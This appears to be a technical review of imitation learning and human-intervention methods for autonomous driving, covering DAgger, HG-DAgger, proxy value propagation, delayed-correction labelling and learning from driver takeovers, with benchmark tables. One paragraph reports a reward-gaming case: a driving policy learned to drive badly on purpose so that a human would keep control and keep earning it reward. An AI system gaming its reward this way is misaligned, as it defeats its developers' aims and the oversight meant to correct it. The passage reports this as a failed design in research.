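A driving system also needs to know where to go, so many research systems receive target points, widely spaced coordinates along the planned route. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) found that nearly all the best systems in CARLA, a popular driving simulator, had learned to steer strongly towards these points. The demonstrated path almost always passes through them, so heading for the next point is easier than working out where the road goes.

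This target point bias can improve test results, because it pulls the car back to its route after it drifts. The car then appears to have learned how to recover, when it has only learned to steer towards the target point. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) report in *LEAD* that their starting model steered sharply towards a target point in the next lane, ignoring the traffic, and did the same when the point was inside an obstacle. These failures occurred even in clear weather on open roads with few other cars, so poor visibility did not cause them.

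### Averaging two good manoeuvres

Suppose that a fallen branch blocks the middle of a wide road. Half the drivers in the recordings pass it 1.5 metres to the left, and half pass 1.5 metres to the right. A network that must give one answer $x$, and learns from the squared error, minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1.5)^2 = x^2 + 2.25$$

The minimum is at $x = 0$, which takes the car straight into the branch. No driver did that, and more recordings of the same kind would not move the minimum. KE:SAI describes the same effect at forks, where the averaged path runs between the lanes.

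Averaging sometimes helps by accident. When the recordings leave it unclear whether to stop or keep going, a system that averages the two slows down. Jaeger and colleagues found that leading systems in CARLA relied on this for some of their braking, so removing the averaging without teaching the car when to brake could make it less safe.

ALVINN had a simple way to keep strong signals for both left and right from cancelling out. Each of its 30 outputs stood for a different steering direction, and the van followed the strongest peak. To steer more finely, the system averaged only the outputs around that peak. ChauffeurNet similarly gives every position on a grid a probability and picks the most likely one.

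Another approach is to predict several complete candidate paths. During training, developers can adjust only the candidate closest to what the driver did. One candidate then specialises in passing on the left and another in passing on the right, so neither is a compromise between the two. A separate component must choose between the candidates, as in the production model that Ren and colleagues studied.

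A diffusion model can learn both manoeuvres without a fixed list of candidates. It starts with a random path and refines it step by step, as an image generator does with a random pattern. In training, the network receives partly scrambled human paths and learns which way to move them to bring them closer to the originals. At first, its best estimate lies between left and right. Once the path leans slightly left, most of the demonstrations that resemble it pass on the left, so the next step moves it further left. A different random start can produce a path that passes on the right.

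### Measured gains from recent fixes

KE:SAI's November 2026 recipe for the small camera-only model that outscored Alpamayo 1 uses a diffusion planner and three stages of training. The network first learns to identify the road and nearby objects from camera images, without receiving the car's speed or route. The second stage trains the planner, which receives the speed but no target points, so at a fork it has to choose a branch from the scene alone. The last stage adds target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead and keeps the image-processing part of the network fixed.

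Even then, training hides each target point 91% of the time, so the planner has to work without all three in about 75% of the examples ($0.91^3 \approx 0.75$). The network also receives a camera image from one second earlier, which it can use to estimate how other cars are moving instead of relying on the car's own speed.

In KE:SAI's tests, adding target points only in the last stage worked better than supplying them from the start, for the same amount of computing. The full training took less than a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. The finished model outperformed Alpamayo 1.5 in NVIDIA's simulator, and across six benchmarks it performed about as well as the best published models that learn only by imitating human driving. These comparisons with other models reflect the whole system, including its data and design, so they don't measure how much each fix contributed.

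*LEAD*, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, measured the effect of each of its changes separately. Its demonstrator is a program that drives in CARLA with perfect knowledge of the simulated world. The program may brake for a pedestrian the student's cameras can't see, which teaches the student to brake for no visible reason. Because it knows every car's exact speed, it can also drive through gaps that are dangerous for a student that has to estimate those speeds.

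Nguyen and colleagues restricted the program to what the student could see. They made it drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room when turning across oncoming traffic. In the original design, a small component added the student's target point after the network had finished analysing the scene. The researchers removed that component and had the network process the point together with the scene. They also gave the student the previous, current and next target points instead of one.

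The table gives the driving score after each change. The score is the share of the route that the car completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every collision or traffic violation. Routes are about 2 kilometres long in Longest6 v2 and about 150 metres in Bench2Drive.

| Version, with each change added to the one before | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrator | 22.5 | 83.6 |
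| Demonstrator limited to what the student can see | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point processed with the scene | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The gains were much larger on the long routes, where errors have more time to build up. The revised program was a better teacher even though it drove about as well as the original (both scored 73 on Longest6 v2). The last gain on the long routes is small compared with the variation between training runs and could be due to chance.

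Violations generally fell, but the car strayed from its route more often. With less target point bias, it no longer steered back after drifting, because the student had relied on that shortcut and still hadn't learned to recover without it.

With more data, better sensors and a larger image network, the final model scored 95 on Bench2Drive and 62 on Longest6 v2. It finished 87% of the short routes without a violation, compared with 97% for the program that taught it. On a scale adjusted for distance, it scored 4 in a town missing from its training data, compared with 15 when the data included that town. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap between student and teacher to compounding errors and the student's inability to recover after leaving the route.

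The paper leaves open whether its approach would help with human demonstrators. People don't have perfect knowledge of the traffic, but they know things that a camera misses. If a driver slows down near a school because they know when classes end, the network's training data includes the action but not the reason for it.

### Text written word by word

A text generator that learns to predict the next word of human writing is also doing behaviour cloning, with words as actions, so the same mathematics can apply. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a system learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct earlier items, then has to continue from its own output. For a small error rate $\varepsilon$, its expected number of mistakes over $T$ items grows with $\varepsilon T^2$. But when Foster and colleagues tested text generators, the quality of the imitation was largely independent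 of length, although the results were less clear-cut than for the walking robot and the Atari game. Small errors are less of a problem in text for several reasons. The generator has access to everything written so far, a word that differs from the original writer's may be just as good, and a later sentence can correct an earlier one. The generator also chooses one word from a set of probabilities, so it doesn't average two good words into a bad one. However, an early mistake in a calculation can make every later line wrong.

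## Correcting a driving system while it drives

Developers can keep small errors from compounding by letting a system drive, finding the situations missing from its recordings, and having a trained supervisor show what to do in them. Most methods for doing this derive from a 2011 algorithm.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues named their algorithm DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

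1. An expert does the task, and the developers train a first policy on the recording, as in behaviour cloning.
2. That policy drives, and the program stores every situation it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The developers add these labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The new policy drives, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the developers keep the policy that did best in testing.

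Suppose the car drifts to within 20 centimetres of the kerb on its right in the second round. No driver in the original recording got that close, but the data now includes that position and the expert's correction, a gentle turn to the left. If the next policy stays clear of the kerb but brakes too late, the next round collects labels for late braking.

Plain copying can cost up to $\varepsilon T^2$ more than the expert over a drive of $T$ steps. Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds of DAgger, at least one of the policies satisfies

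$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

As before, $J$ is the expected cost of a drive, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. $\varepsilon_N$ is the average error that the best single policy would make over the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is an amount that does not grow with $T$. The extra cost therefore grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$, unless even the expert could not recover from a mistake, because $u$ can then grow with $T$ too. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped training loss with a single lowest point, which deep networks don't have.

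Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Each round covered one lap, or about 1,000 game images, and a person supplied the right joystick position for each image. Plain copying did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. Fifteen rounds contain about 50 minutes of driving, at the game's rate of five steering decisions a second.

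In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations included no examples of what to do when pressed up against one, and a policy that copied it often got stuck there. DAgger collected labels for those positions.

### Why people label badly without control

A planning program can label a situation with the correct action without driving the car. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why people find this much harder. Drivers rely on seeing how the car responds when they turn the wheel, and they adjust accordingly. In the basic form of DAgger, the learner controls the car and the expert's steering has no effect. An expert who sees the car running wide in a bend may turn the wheel, get no response and turn it further. DAgger then stores the exaggerated angle as the correct one.

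DAgger can also share control between the expert and the learner, using a weighted coin toss at each step to decide which one the car follows. The expert's steering then works only some of the time, which feels like a delay in the controls. Kelly and colleagues compare this with aviation, where pilots who sense that they have less control tend to overcorrect and can make the aircraft swing back and forth. Giving the expert more control improves the labels but exposes fewer of the learner's mistakes, and if the expert has full control, the method is behaviour cloning again. Another problem on a real road is that a half-trained policy is driving the car while the expert labels.

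### Letting the supervisor take the wheel

In HG-DAgger (HG stands for "human-gated"), the learner drives until the supervisor thinks it has become unsafe. The supervisor then takes over, brings the car back to a safe position and returns control. The supervisor has uninterrupted control during the takeover, so the steering feels normal. Only the supervisor's actions during takeovers go into the training data, and the developers retrain the policy after each round.

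Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the learner had to weave between stationary cars spaced roughly 30 metres apart. Every method started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 recorded actions, and then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds as the learner's share of control grew. The researchers suspect that the feeling of lag had begun to make the labels less accurate.

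Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. A safety driver watched the road while the teacher used a separate wheel and pedals. In tests of roughly a kilometre per method, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle. DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's did neither. They treat these results as a reason for more testing, since a kilometre is too short to rank the methods.

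The takeovers also helped set a warning threshold. The learner was a group of networks, and their disagreement served as a measure of doubt. The program logged the doubt at every takeover and used the average of the last quarter of the log as the threshold. In simulation, the finished policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started above the threshold as when it started below it.

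### Learning when nobody steps in

HG-DAgger discards everything the learner did on its own, although a supervisor who keeps their hands off the wheel is also giving an opinion. Expert Intervention Learning, which Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, introduced, uses those moments too. It trains a network to give each action $a$ in each situation $s$ a cost $Q(s,a)$, and the policy picks the cheapest action. The supervisor's behaviour sets three kinds of target:

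- While the learner drives and nobody steps in, its actions are good enough, so their cost should be at most a threshold $B$.
- In the last stretch before a takeover, its actions are bad, so their cost should be above $B$.
- During a takeover, the supervisor's action should cost less than any alternative in the same situation.

The penalties for missing the first two targets are $\max(0, Q-B)$ and $\max(0, B-Q)$. With $B = 0$, a good-enough action with a cost of −2 adds no penalty, and one with a cost of 3 adds a penalty of 3. A similar penalty applies whenever the supervisor's action has a higher cost than an alternative.

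When a rally car skids towards the edge of the track and the supervisor rescues it, HG-DAgger collects data on how to steer back. Spencer and colleagues' method also penalises the driving that took the car towards the edge, so the car should need rescuing less often.

On a simulated and a real driving task, the learner learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute. Spencer and colleagues count only the time the person spent driving, not the time spent watching. The method also assumes that a supervisor steps in as soon as the driving stops being good enough. If the supervisor is slow, the program labels bad driving as good.

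### Turning takeovers into values

Reinforcement learning offers another way to use the learner's own driving. Many of its methods train a network to estimate the long-run value of each action, and the policy picks the action with the highest value. These values normally come from a reward. In proxy value propagation, which Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe, they come from takeovers. At each moment of a takeover, training pushes the value of the person's action $a_h$ towards +1 and the value of the learner's overruled action $a_n$ towards −1, by reducing

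$$\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2$$

A high $Q$ is good here, although it was bad for Spencer and colleagues. For every recorded step, including those when nobody intervened, training also pulls $Q(s,a)$ towards $\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. This spreads values from a few labelled moments to many unlabelled ones. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, an action that leads to a situation worth 1 is worth 0.9, and the action before it is worth 0.81.

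A seemingly simpler scheme, giving a reward of +1 for the person's actions and −1 for the overruled ones, does not work with the usual update. That update requires knowing what situation followed each action, and the car never carries out the overruled ones. Only the +1 remains, and the learner receives it whenever a person is driving. In a preliminary experiment by Peng and colleagues, this reward encouraged constant bad driving, because that kept the person at the wheel. The policy learned nothing useful no matter how much help it got.

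In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used proxy value propagation on real roads at Tianjin University. In their version, the network predicts a range of possible values for each action instead of a single number. The test vehicle received 240 distance readings to nearby obstacles, its position in the lane and the next 30 points on its route. It set its steering and acceleration ten times a second for 100,000 steps, or about 2.8 hours, although the paper reports about two.

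For the first 10,000 steps the vehicle moved almost at random, and the supervisor took over often. Takeovers became rarer until about step 50,000, when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and the takeover rate jumped. The rate fell again by step 60,000, and by step 80,000 the vehicle could complete the route without help. It then drove a second route, where it passed a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction. These single examples show that training on a real vehicle is feasible, but not how often the vehicle fails.

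In simulation, the method reached its destination in 83% of test runs after 50,000 steps, 14,800 of them under human control. Ordinary proxy value propagation succeeded in 80%, a difference well within the variation between runs, and HG-DAgger in 30%. The best standard reinforcement learning method reached 77%, but it needed a million steps and had about 7,400 collisions in training, compared with about 32 when a person supervised.

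### Extending one correction into the future

A car that makes a mistake now will probably make it again a fraction of a second later, so the supervisor may have to correct the same error several times. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a way for the car to learn more from each correction. Before the car acts, a simple program predicts where it will be over the next second if it keeps repeating its planned action. The screen shows this path as a line of dots, and the supervisor takes over if the path leads into trouble.

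The learner then applies the correction to the first four predicted positions as well. Suppose that the car is heading for a parked van and the supervisor steers left. The training data records that steering left is better than carrying on, both now and at each of the next four tenths of a second along the path the car would have taken. Each of these records works as a preference comparison, with the loss

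$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde{s}) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid \tilde{s})\big)$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is a predicted situation, $\pi(a \mid \tilde{s})$ is the probability that the policy gives to an action there, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The loss falls as the supervisor's action becomes more likely relative to the overruled one. Training combines this with ordinary imitation of what the supervisor did.

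Predicting too few positions leaves the dangerous ones just ahead out of the data, while predicting too many produces wrong labels, because the gentle turn that avoids the van from 20 metres away won't avoid it from two. In Cai and colleagues' driving tests, predicting four positions worked best, and longer horizons eventually made performance worse.

Five students with driving licences and gaming experience supervised the learner in a simulator with heavy traffic. After 10,000 steps, the policy succeeded in 76% of test runs, compared with 46% for proxy value propagation. The students also drove for fewer steps, 2,900 instead of 4,900. The session took 12 minutes. A policy cloned from 20,000 steps of purely human driving never reached its destination. Expert Intervention Learning succeeded only 1% of the time, far below what its original results would suggest, but a competing team ran this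 test, and on a different task.

In a separate test with a software supervisor, removing the comparisons cut the success rate from 81% to 42%. Removing the imitation instead cut it to 4%, because comparisons alone don't keep the policy close to sensible driving. The software doesn't look at the dots, so this test measures the learning rule but not how much the display helps a person.

### When the correction comes late

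All these methods work best when the supervisor reacts promptly. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) examines what happens when the supervisor reacts late. If a car drifts off the road and the supervisor grabs the wheel just before it hits a tree, the data includes an example of avoiding a tree but none of correcting the first half-metre of drift, when a light touch on the wheel would have been enough.

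To measure the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues used HG-DAgger to train a simulated walking figure on three sets of corrections. The sets were the same size and differed only in how late the corrections came.

| Delay | Average score |
|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 |
| Average | 3,714 |
| High | 3,343 |

When corrections came with a high delay, the score fell by about a fifth and runs ended early about three times as often, even though the number of corrections was the same.

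Their remedy, Learning from Delayed Intervention, asks the supervisor how late each takeover was. The supervisor picks one of four levels:

1. The car has made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation.
2. It has made a serious mistake that will lead to a crash within ten steps, or has slowed badly or missed a clear chance to finish.
3. It will crash or leave the road unless someone acts at once.
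4. It has already crashed, or the takeover came too late to save it.

These levels are based on a simple model of a supervisor, who adds up the car's errors over a recent window and steps in when the total passes a personal limit. A distracted supervisor has a high limit. The model can be used to compare stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover at level 2 must have been worse than one that passed without a takeover at level 1 or 2. It can't be compared with a stretch that passed without a takeover at level 3, because a supervisor with that high a limit may have let equally bad driving go by.

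The program learns a penalty for each action from many such pairs, using the same formula as for preference comparisons. It also adds random errors to the supervisor's actions and learns to give larger errors a higher penalty. The policy then learns to imitate the supervisor and to avoid high-penalty actions, even where nobody took over.

People supervised the driving tests in a simple simulator that shows the road from above. Without being prompted to delay, they sometimes responded late, either because they missed an error or because they saw it and waited to see whether the car would recover. They took over more than 2,200 times on the four-lane highway. The table gives the share of test runs that ended in a crash or off the road, and the average distance in the simulator's units.

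| Method on the highway | Runs ending in a crash or off the road | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1.00 | 130 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 510 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.83 | 513 |
| Learning from Delayed Intervention | 0.34 | 928 |
| The same, with rough delay levels | 0.58 | 706 |
| The same, without extra unsupervised runs | 0.50 | 833 |

The drop from 0.85 to 0.34 overstates what the delay levels achieve, because the new method also learned from extra runs that nobody supervised, which HG-DAgger cannot use. Without those runs the figure is 0.50, still a large improvement. Accurate levels also matter, since the figure rose to 0.58 when the program used the delay the researchers had asked for instead of the one the supervisor reported.

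Expert Intervention Learning did worst because it treats driving as good until shortly before a takeover. When supervisors were slow to intervene, it labeled many of the actions that caused the trouble as good. Zhu and colleagues tried marking a longer stretch before each takeover as bad, but this also performed poorly, probably because the stretch included harmless actions.

The benefit was smaller elsewhere. At a roundabout, the share of failed runs fell from 0.36 to 0.24. At a junction, it fell only from 0.45 to 0.40, and the learner completed the turn no more often than with HG-DAgger. Other simulated cars at the junction sometimes crashed into one another and blocked the road, which limited how well any method could do.

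### What software teachers and simple simulators leave out

The walking-figure experiment used a software expert because the figure is too complicated for a person to control. This let the researchers set the delay precisely, which they couldn't have done with people. But the software applies the same limit to every error, while a person's delays vary with attention and trust, both of which change over a long shift.

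Cai and colleagues tested seven correction methods with both human and software teachers. The software driver was worse than a person, reaching its destination in 83% of runs against 95%, yet every method produced a better policy with the software teacher. Proxy value propagation, for example, had a success rate of 56% instead of 46%. Some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. The software probably taught better because it always took over by the same rule, whenever it predicted that the car would crash, leave the road or slow to a crawl. Results with software teachers therefore probably overstate what people can teach.

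Simple simulators also remove the danger of collecting takeovers. The highway experiment needed thousands of them, many of them late. On a real motorway, a level 3 takeover is a near miss and a level 4 may be a crash, so no developer could collect that data there on purpose. A supervisor looking down on a flat picture of the road can also see every car at once, and doesn't have to judge speeds through a windscreen or wonder what the sensors have missed.

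### Choosing who corrects, when to hand back and what counts as bad

Supervisors are usually trained, and the training seems worth the time. Cai and colleagues had students practise until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. On a real car, one person can teach while another is responsible for safety, as in Kelly and colleagues' work, so that the teacher's slow reactions need not cause an accident.

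The car can also request a takeover. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the car predicts the next few moments and combines the expected danger with its uncertainty. When the result passes a threshold, control goes to an expert, who may be a person or another program. The threshold drops when recent predictions have been wrong, so requests come sooner in unfamiliar places. The supervisor then has less watching to do, but the method can't catch mistakes the car makes with high confidence. Spencer and colleagues also warn that people find sudden requests for control more tiring than takeovers they start themselves. On public roads, requests make more sense as an addition to a watching supervisor than as a replacement.

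*Learning from Human Driving* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule to start takeovers, based on the distance to obstacles, the distance from the planned path and how far events differ from what the car predicted. People corrected three existing driving models with a keyboard in the CARLA simulator, and the models' driving scores rose by 32% to 47%. Once trained, the system blends the original policy's action with the action of a policy learned from the corrections. This makes the change of control smooth, but it could bring back the averaging problem when the two policies would pass an obstacle on different sides.

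The supervisor has to judge when to hand control back to the policy. Doing so too early leaves the car still heading toward the problem, but waiting another minute fills the data with ordinary driving that the policy could already copy. Kelly and colleagues' rule is to wait until the car is safe and stable. On their test car, the supervisor could take control by turning the wheel but had to press a button to give it back, so nobody could do so by accident.

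The hardest choice is which of the car's actions to label as bad. HG-DAgger labels none of them as bad, which is safe but wasteful. Proxy value propagation marks only the action that the supervisor overruled, and its update rule can still give a high value to the actions that led up to the takeover, because a good action was still available at that point. Marking those earlier actions as bad too solves this problem, but only if the developers know roughly when the mistake began. They can postpone this decision by recording the car's planned action alongside the supervisor's throughout the drive. Zhu and colleagues note that supervisors can report their delays after all the driving is over, so developers could replay each takeover then and ask the supervisor how long the delay was.

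## Learning from the takeovers of ordinary drivers

Supervisors in experiments have the job of taking over when the policy goes wrong. Ordinary drivers using driver assistance may take over for the same reason, but they may also want to go faster, have changed their mind about the route, or have pressed a pedal by accident. The log looks much the same in all these cases, with control passing from the software to a person. It also doesn't show whether the person reacted late.

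In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked drivers to note why they had taken over from a system that controls the car's speed. Most often, they wanted a different speed for reasons unrelated to other traffic, such as a bend or a change of speed limit. Drivers who made more of these optional corrections were less satisfied with the system. These takeovers show what drivers prefer rather than where the system made errors.

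When a system also steers, drivers more often take over because of what the car does. In the logs that Ren and colleagues studied, 35.8% of takeovers involved navigation, 33.5% lane changes and 22.3% avoiding obstacles. De Winter, Verschoor and colleagues (2024) report in *Once a driver, always a driver* that people's manual driving style persists when they take over, so even when a correction is justified, an impatient driver will probably make it impatiently.

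### Sorting takeovers by reason

One way to deal with the ambiguity is to discard takeovers that don't point to a fault. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (*DTCCL*, 2025) did this for automated buses with safety drivers on fixed routes in China. They rebuilt each takeover in a simulator and had the same policy drive the scene again. If the policy handled the scene, they treated the takeover as casual. They kept 756 cases in which it consistently failed. This method avoids guessing why the driver took over, but it also discards takeovers prompted by driving that was safe but unpleasant.

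*DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks instead for behaviour by other road users that was rare in the policy's training. A network learns from the policy's training history how other road users tend to move. For each road user near the car, it generates 1,000 plausible positions one second into the future. If the real position has a probability below 0.01%, the behaviour counts as unfamiliar. The program works back from the takeover to the first unfamiliar behaviour and treats that as the start of the cause. If it finds none, it classifies the takeover as casual and ignores it.

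This method correctly classified 92.5% of 2,400 "casual" cases, which were frames of normal driving in which nobody had taken over. The result shows that the method rarely raises a false alarm, but it provides little evidence about why real drivers intervene. The method also considers only other road users, so if a driver took over because the car had missed its turn on an empty road, the method would classify the takeover as casual.

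Identifying when the cause of a takeover began made training much more effective. Zhou and colleagues analysed 2,843 robotaxi takeovers in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt 200 of them in simulation. Half involved a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road, and half involved a vehicle cutting in sharply. The driving policy trained on fewer than 5% of the cases, in versions where traffic could vary around the dangerous behaviour. It then passed 82% of the crossing tests and 81% of the cut-in tests, compared with 55% and 58% for a policy trained on plain replays.

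The policy hardly improved when practice began at the moment of takeover, because the situation had already gone wrong by then. Starting as early as possible wasn't best either. When the starting point was chosen at random, the car became so cautious that it got stuck in 39% of the crossing tests.

### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues use takeovers without working out the reason for each one. After removing damaged recordings, they had 11,162 takeover segments, totalling about four million frames. The segments came from both drivers and safety testers, but the researchers don't report the proportions, so it isn't clear how much of the data comes from ordinary owners.

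Copying these recordings is risky because the model learns from six-second paths, which can include both the software's driving and the driver's. For a frame recorded two seconds before a driver grabbed the wheel, the path contains two seconds of the software's driving and four seconds of the driver's. If the software was making a mistake, a model that copies the whole path learns to make the mistake and then fix it. If the takeover was unnecessary, the model learns to abandon a good manoeuvre halfway.

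For each frame, the method therefore builds a set of alternative paths. Five of them move the human correction earlier, by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds. If $p(s)$ is the car's recorded position $s$ seconds after the frame, the path with a shift of $\Delta$ seconds is

$$\tau_\Delta(s) = p(s+\Delta) - p(\Delta)$$

The first term takes the recording from $\Delta$ seconds later, and the subtraction shifts the result to start at the car's current position. With $\Delta = 2$, the path in the example begins with the driver's correction. The recording runs well past the takeover, so it is always long enough to fill six seconds.

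Making a correction earlier can produce a bad path. On a sharply curved ramp, for example, some of the shifted paths left the road. The program rejects a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second, or its heading by more than 30 degrees, and uses a slightly altered copy of the recorded path instead. It also adds the model's own 32 plans and three randomly altered versions of each. With the five shifted or replacement paths and the recorded path, that makes $32 \times 4 + 5 + 1 = 134$ candidates.

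A second network, the scorer, ranks the candidate paths for each scene. It mostly learns to favour the candidate closest to the path the car actually took. For the six seconds before a takeover, this training objective has only a tenth of its usual weight, and a preference loss pushes the recorded path's score below the alternatives' average score. The takeover counts against the recorded path but doesn't show which alternative was better, since nobody drove any of them. Training still treats uninterrupted driving as good, even if the driver simply wasn't paying attention.

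The scorer is useful but imprecise. On a separate set of expert driving, its top choice was on average 1.56 metres from the human's path, while the closest available candidate averaged 0.33 metres. Ren and colleagues therefore let a candidate replace the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scores more than 0.1 higher than the recorded path.

In a sample of the training data, this replaced 34% of the paths before takeovers. Without the restrictions, the figure rose to 78% and the trained model did slightly worse, succeeding in 79.4% of test scenes instead of 81.4%. The last step is to retrain the planning part of the deployed model on the revised paths. The car doesn't run the scorer, so the method adds no computation while driving.

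### Results in reconstructed scenes

Ren and colleagues tested the models on takeovers excluded from training. They rebuilt each takeover as a three-dimensional scene so that a simulator could produce new camera images and laser readings as the car moved off its original path. A run succeeded if the model's output was valid and the car hit no road user, obstacle or kerb. The comparison covers 587 scenes. "Bypass" means getting round an obstacle when there is oncoming traffic.

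| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Revised paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Bypass | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

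Copying the takeovers as recorded added 26 successful scenes overall, with the largest gains in left turns and in meeting oncoming traffic. But the model succeeded in five fewer scenes where another vehicle cut in, and in one fewer bypass. Losses that small could be chance, but they are also consistent with drivers correcting late, since a cut-in leaves little time to respond. With the revised paths, the model succeeded in 14 more cut-in scenes and five more bypasses than the deployed version.

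In one reconstructed scene, a pedestrian stepped into the car's path. The deployed model braked at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian. The retrained model braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8 metres per second squared, and slowed almost to a stop.

The success rate was 75.3% with only the half-second shift, 75.9% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, and 81.5% when the shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds were added. Many corrections may therefore have needed to start at least two seconds earlier, which is longer than a simple reaction time. Without the randomly altered plans, the rate fell to 73.2%. These differences are rough, because the paper gives one result for each setting and does not measure how much repeated training runs vary.

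The other traffic in the simulator repeats its recorded movements, whatever the new model does. If the model brakes two seconds earlier, the car behind doesn't react and may run into it. An oncoming driver who gave way in the recording gives way again. The test can therefore be too harsh or too lenient. It also barely measures navigation, the most common problem in the logs, because a car that missed its turn without hitting anything would pass the checks that the paper lists. Every scene comes from a takeover, so the results don't show whether ordinary driving changed. Ren and colleagues report no road test of the retrained model.

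### Getting more from a few takeovers

The bus study had far fewer cases, so Yang and colleagues made variations of each one. In a safe version, the program moves the bus slightly or removes road users who don't affect its decision. In an unsafe version, it might insert a slow vehicle ahead or push the bus towards a collision. Training makes the network's internal description of the original scene similar to its description of the safe version and different from its description of the unsafe one. The network also imitates the human correction in the original and safe versions, but never the driving in the unsafe ones.

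They tested the policies in simulation on more than 2,500 scenes from past takeovers and gave each policy a combined score for safety, comfort and progress. The original policy scored 44.56, and direct imitation raised that to 51.53. Adding only the safe versions made no real difference (51.23), but adding the contrast with unsafe ones raised the score to 69.66. That is 35% higher than direct imitation and 56% higher than the original policy, and neither figure matches the study's headline improvement of 48.6%.

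In one case the bus had detected a red light but planned to drive on, and after training it planned to stop. Comfort fell slightly, from 61.3 to 58.7. Buses on fixed routes repeatedly pass through the same difficult places, so cars without fixed routes might gain less from this method.

### Takeovers with a known cause

Some researchers avoid the ambiguity by having software take over instead of a person. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule-based program with perfect information from the CARLA simulator. The program takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs sharply from the policy's. The policy first imitates these corrections, then learns to prefer them to its own actions. Its driving score rose from 61.82 to 71.39, and the share of routes it completed on time without a violation rose from 25.35% to 40.83%. The gains levelled off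 after four rounds, which Liu and colleagues attribute to limits in the underlying model. For instance, it detects traffic lights but doesn't identify their colour.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, extended the training of their model, TakeVLA, back to the second before each takeover. The expert hadn't acted yet, so there was no expert steering or braking to copy. But TakeVLA writes a short description of what it is about to do and then drives accordingly, so the researchers gave it better descriptions to learn. When the expert program had taken over to prevent a crash, the new description began "Stop now to avoid a collision".

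After three rounds, which also included practice in reconstructed takeover scenes, TakeVLA's driving score rose from 84.79 to 89.72 and its success rate from 64.84% to 73.73%. Its average time to collision, the time the car would take to reach a road user ahead if neither changed speed, rose by 11.76%. In the first round, learning from the takeovers alone raised this time from 7.23 to about 7.5 seconds, and adding the descriptions of the preceding second raised it to 7.99. The model did best when 20% of its examples came from takeovers and the seconds before them, and worst when all its examples did.

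The descriptions depend on knowing why the program took over, which is easy because its rules are known. An ordinary driver's log doesn't include the reason for a takeover, so a developer would have to infer it or ask the driver. In *CoReVLA* (2025), people supervise the driving model in an immersive simulator. Their takeovers involve human judgement and delay without the danger of real driving, but they don't reflect the mixed motives of someone driving to work.

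### Learning one driver's preferred speeds

When a driver presses the accelerator out of impatience, this is a nuisance for a company that wants one safe policy, but useful if the aim is to suit that driver. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested a Porsche system that remembers such corrections. The standard version controls speed but not steering, uses a map to slow down for bends and speed limits, and forgets the driver's corrections after each trip.

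The adaptive version stores a speed for every point on the route. When the driver presses a pedal, it first stretches the correction backwards to allow for a late reaction:

$$d' = d - 0.5\,(d_{\text{end}} - d)$$

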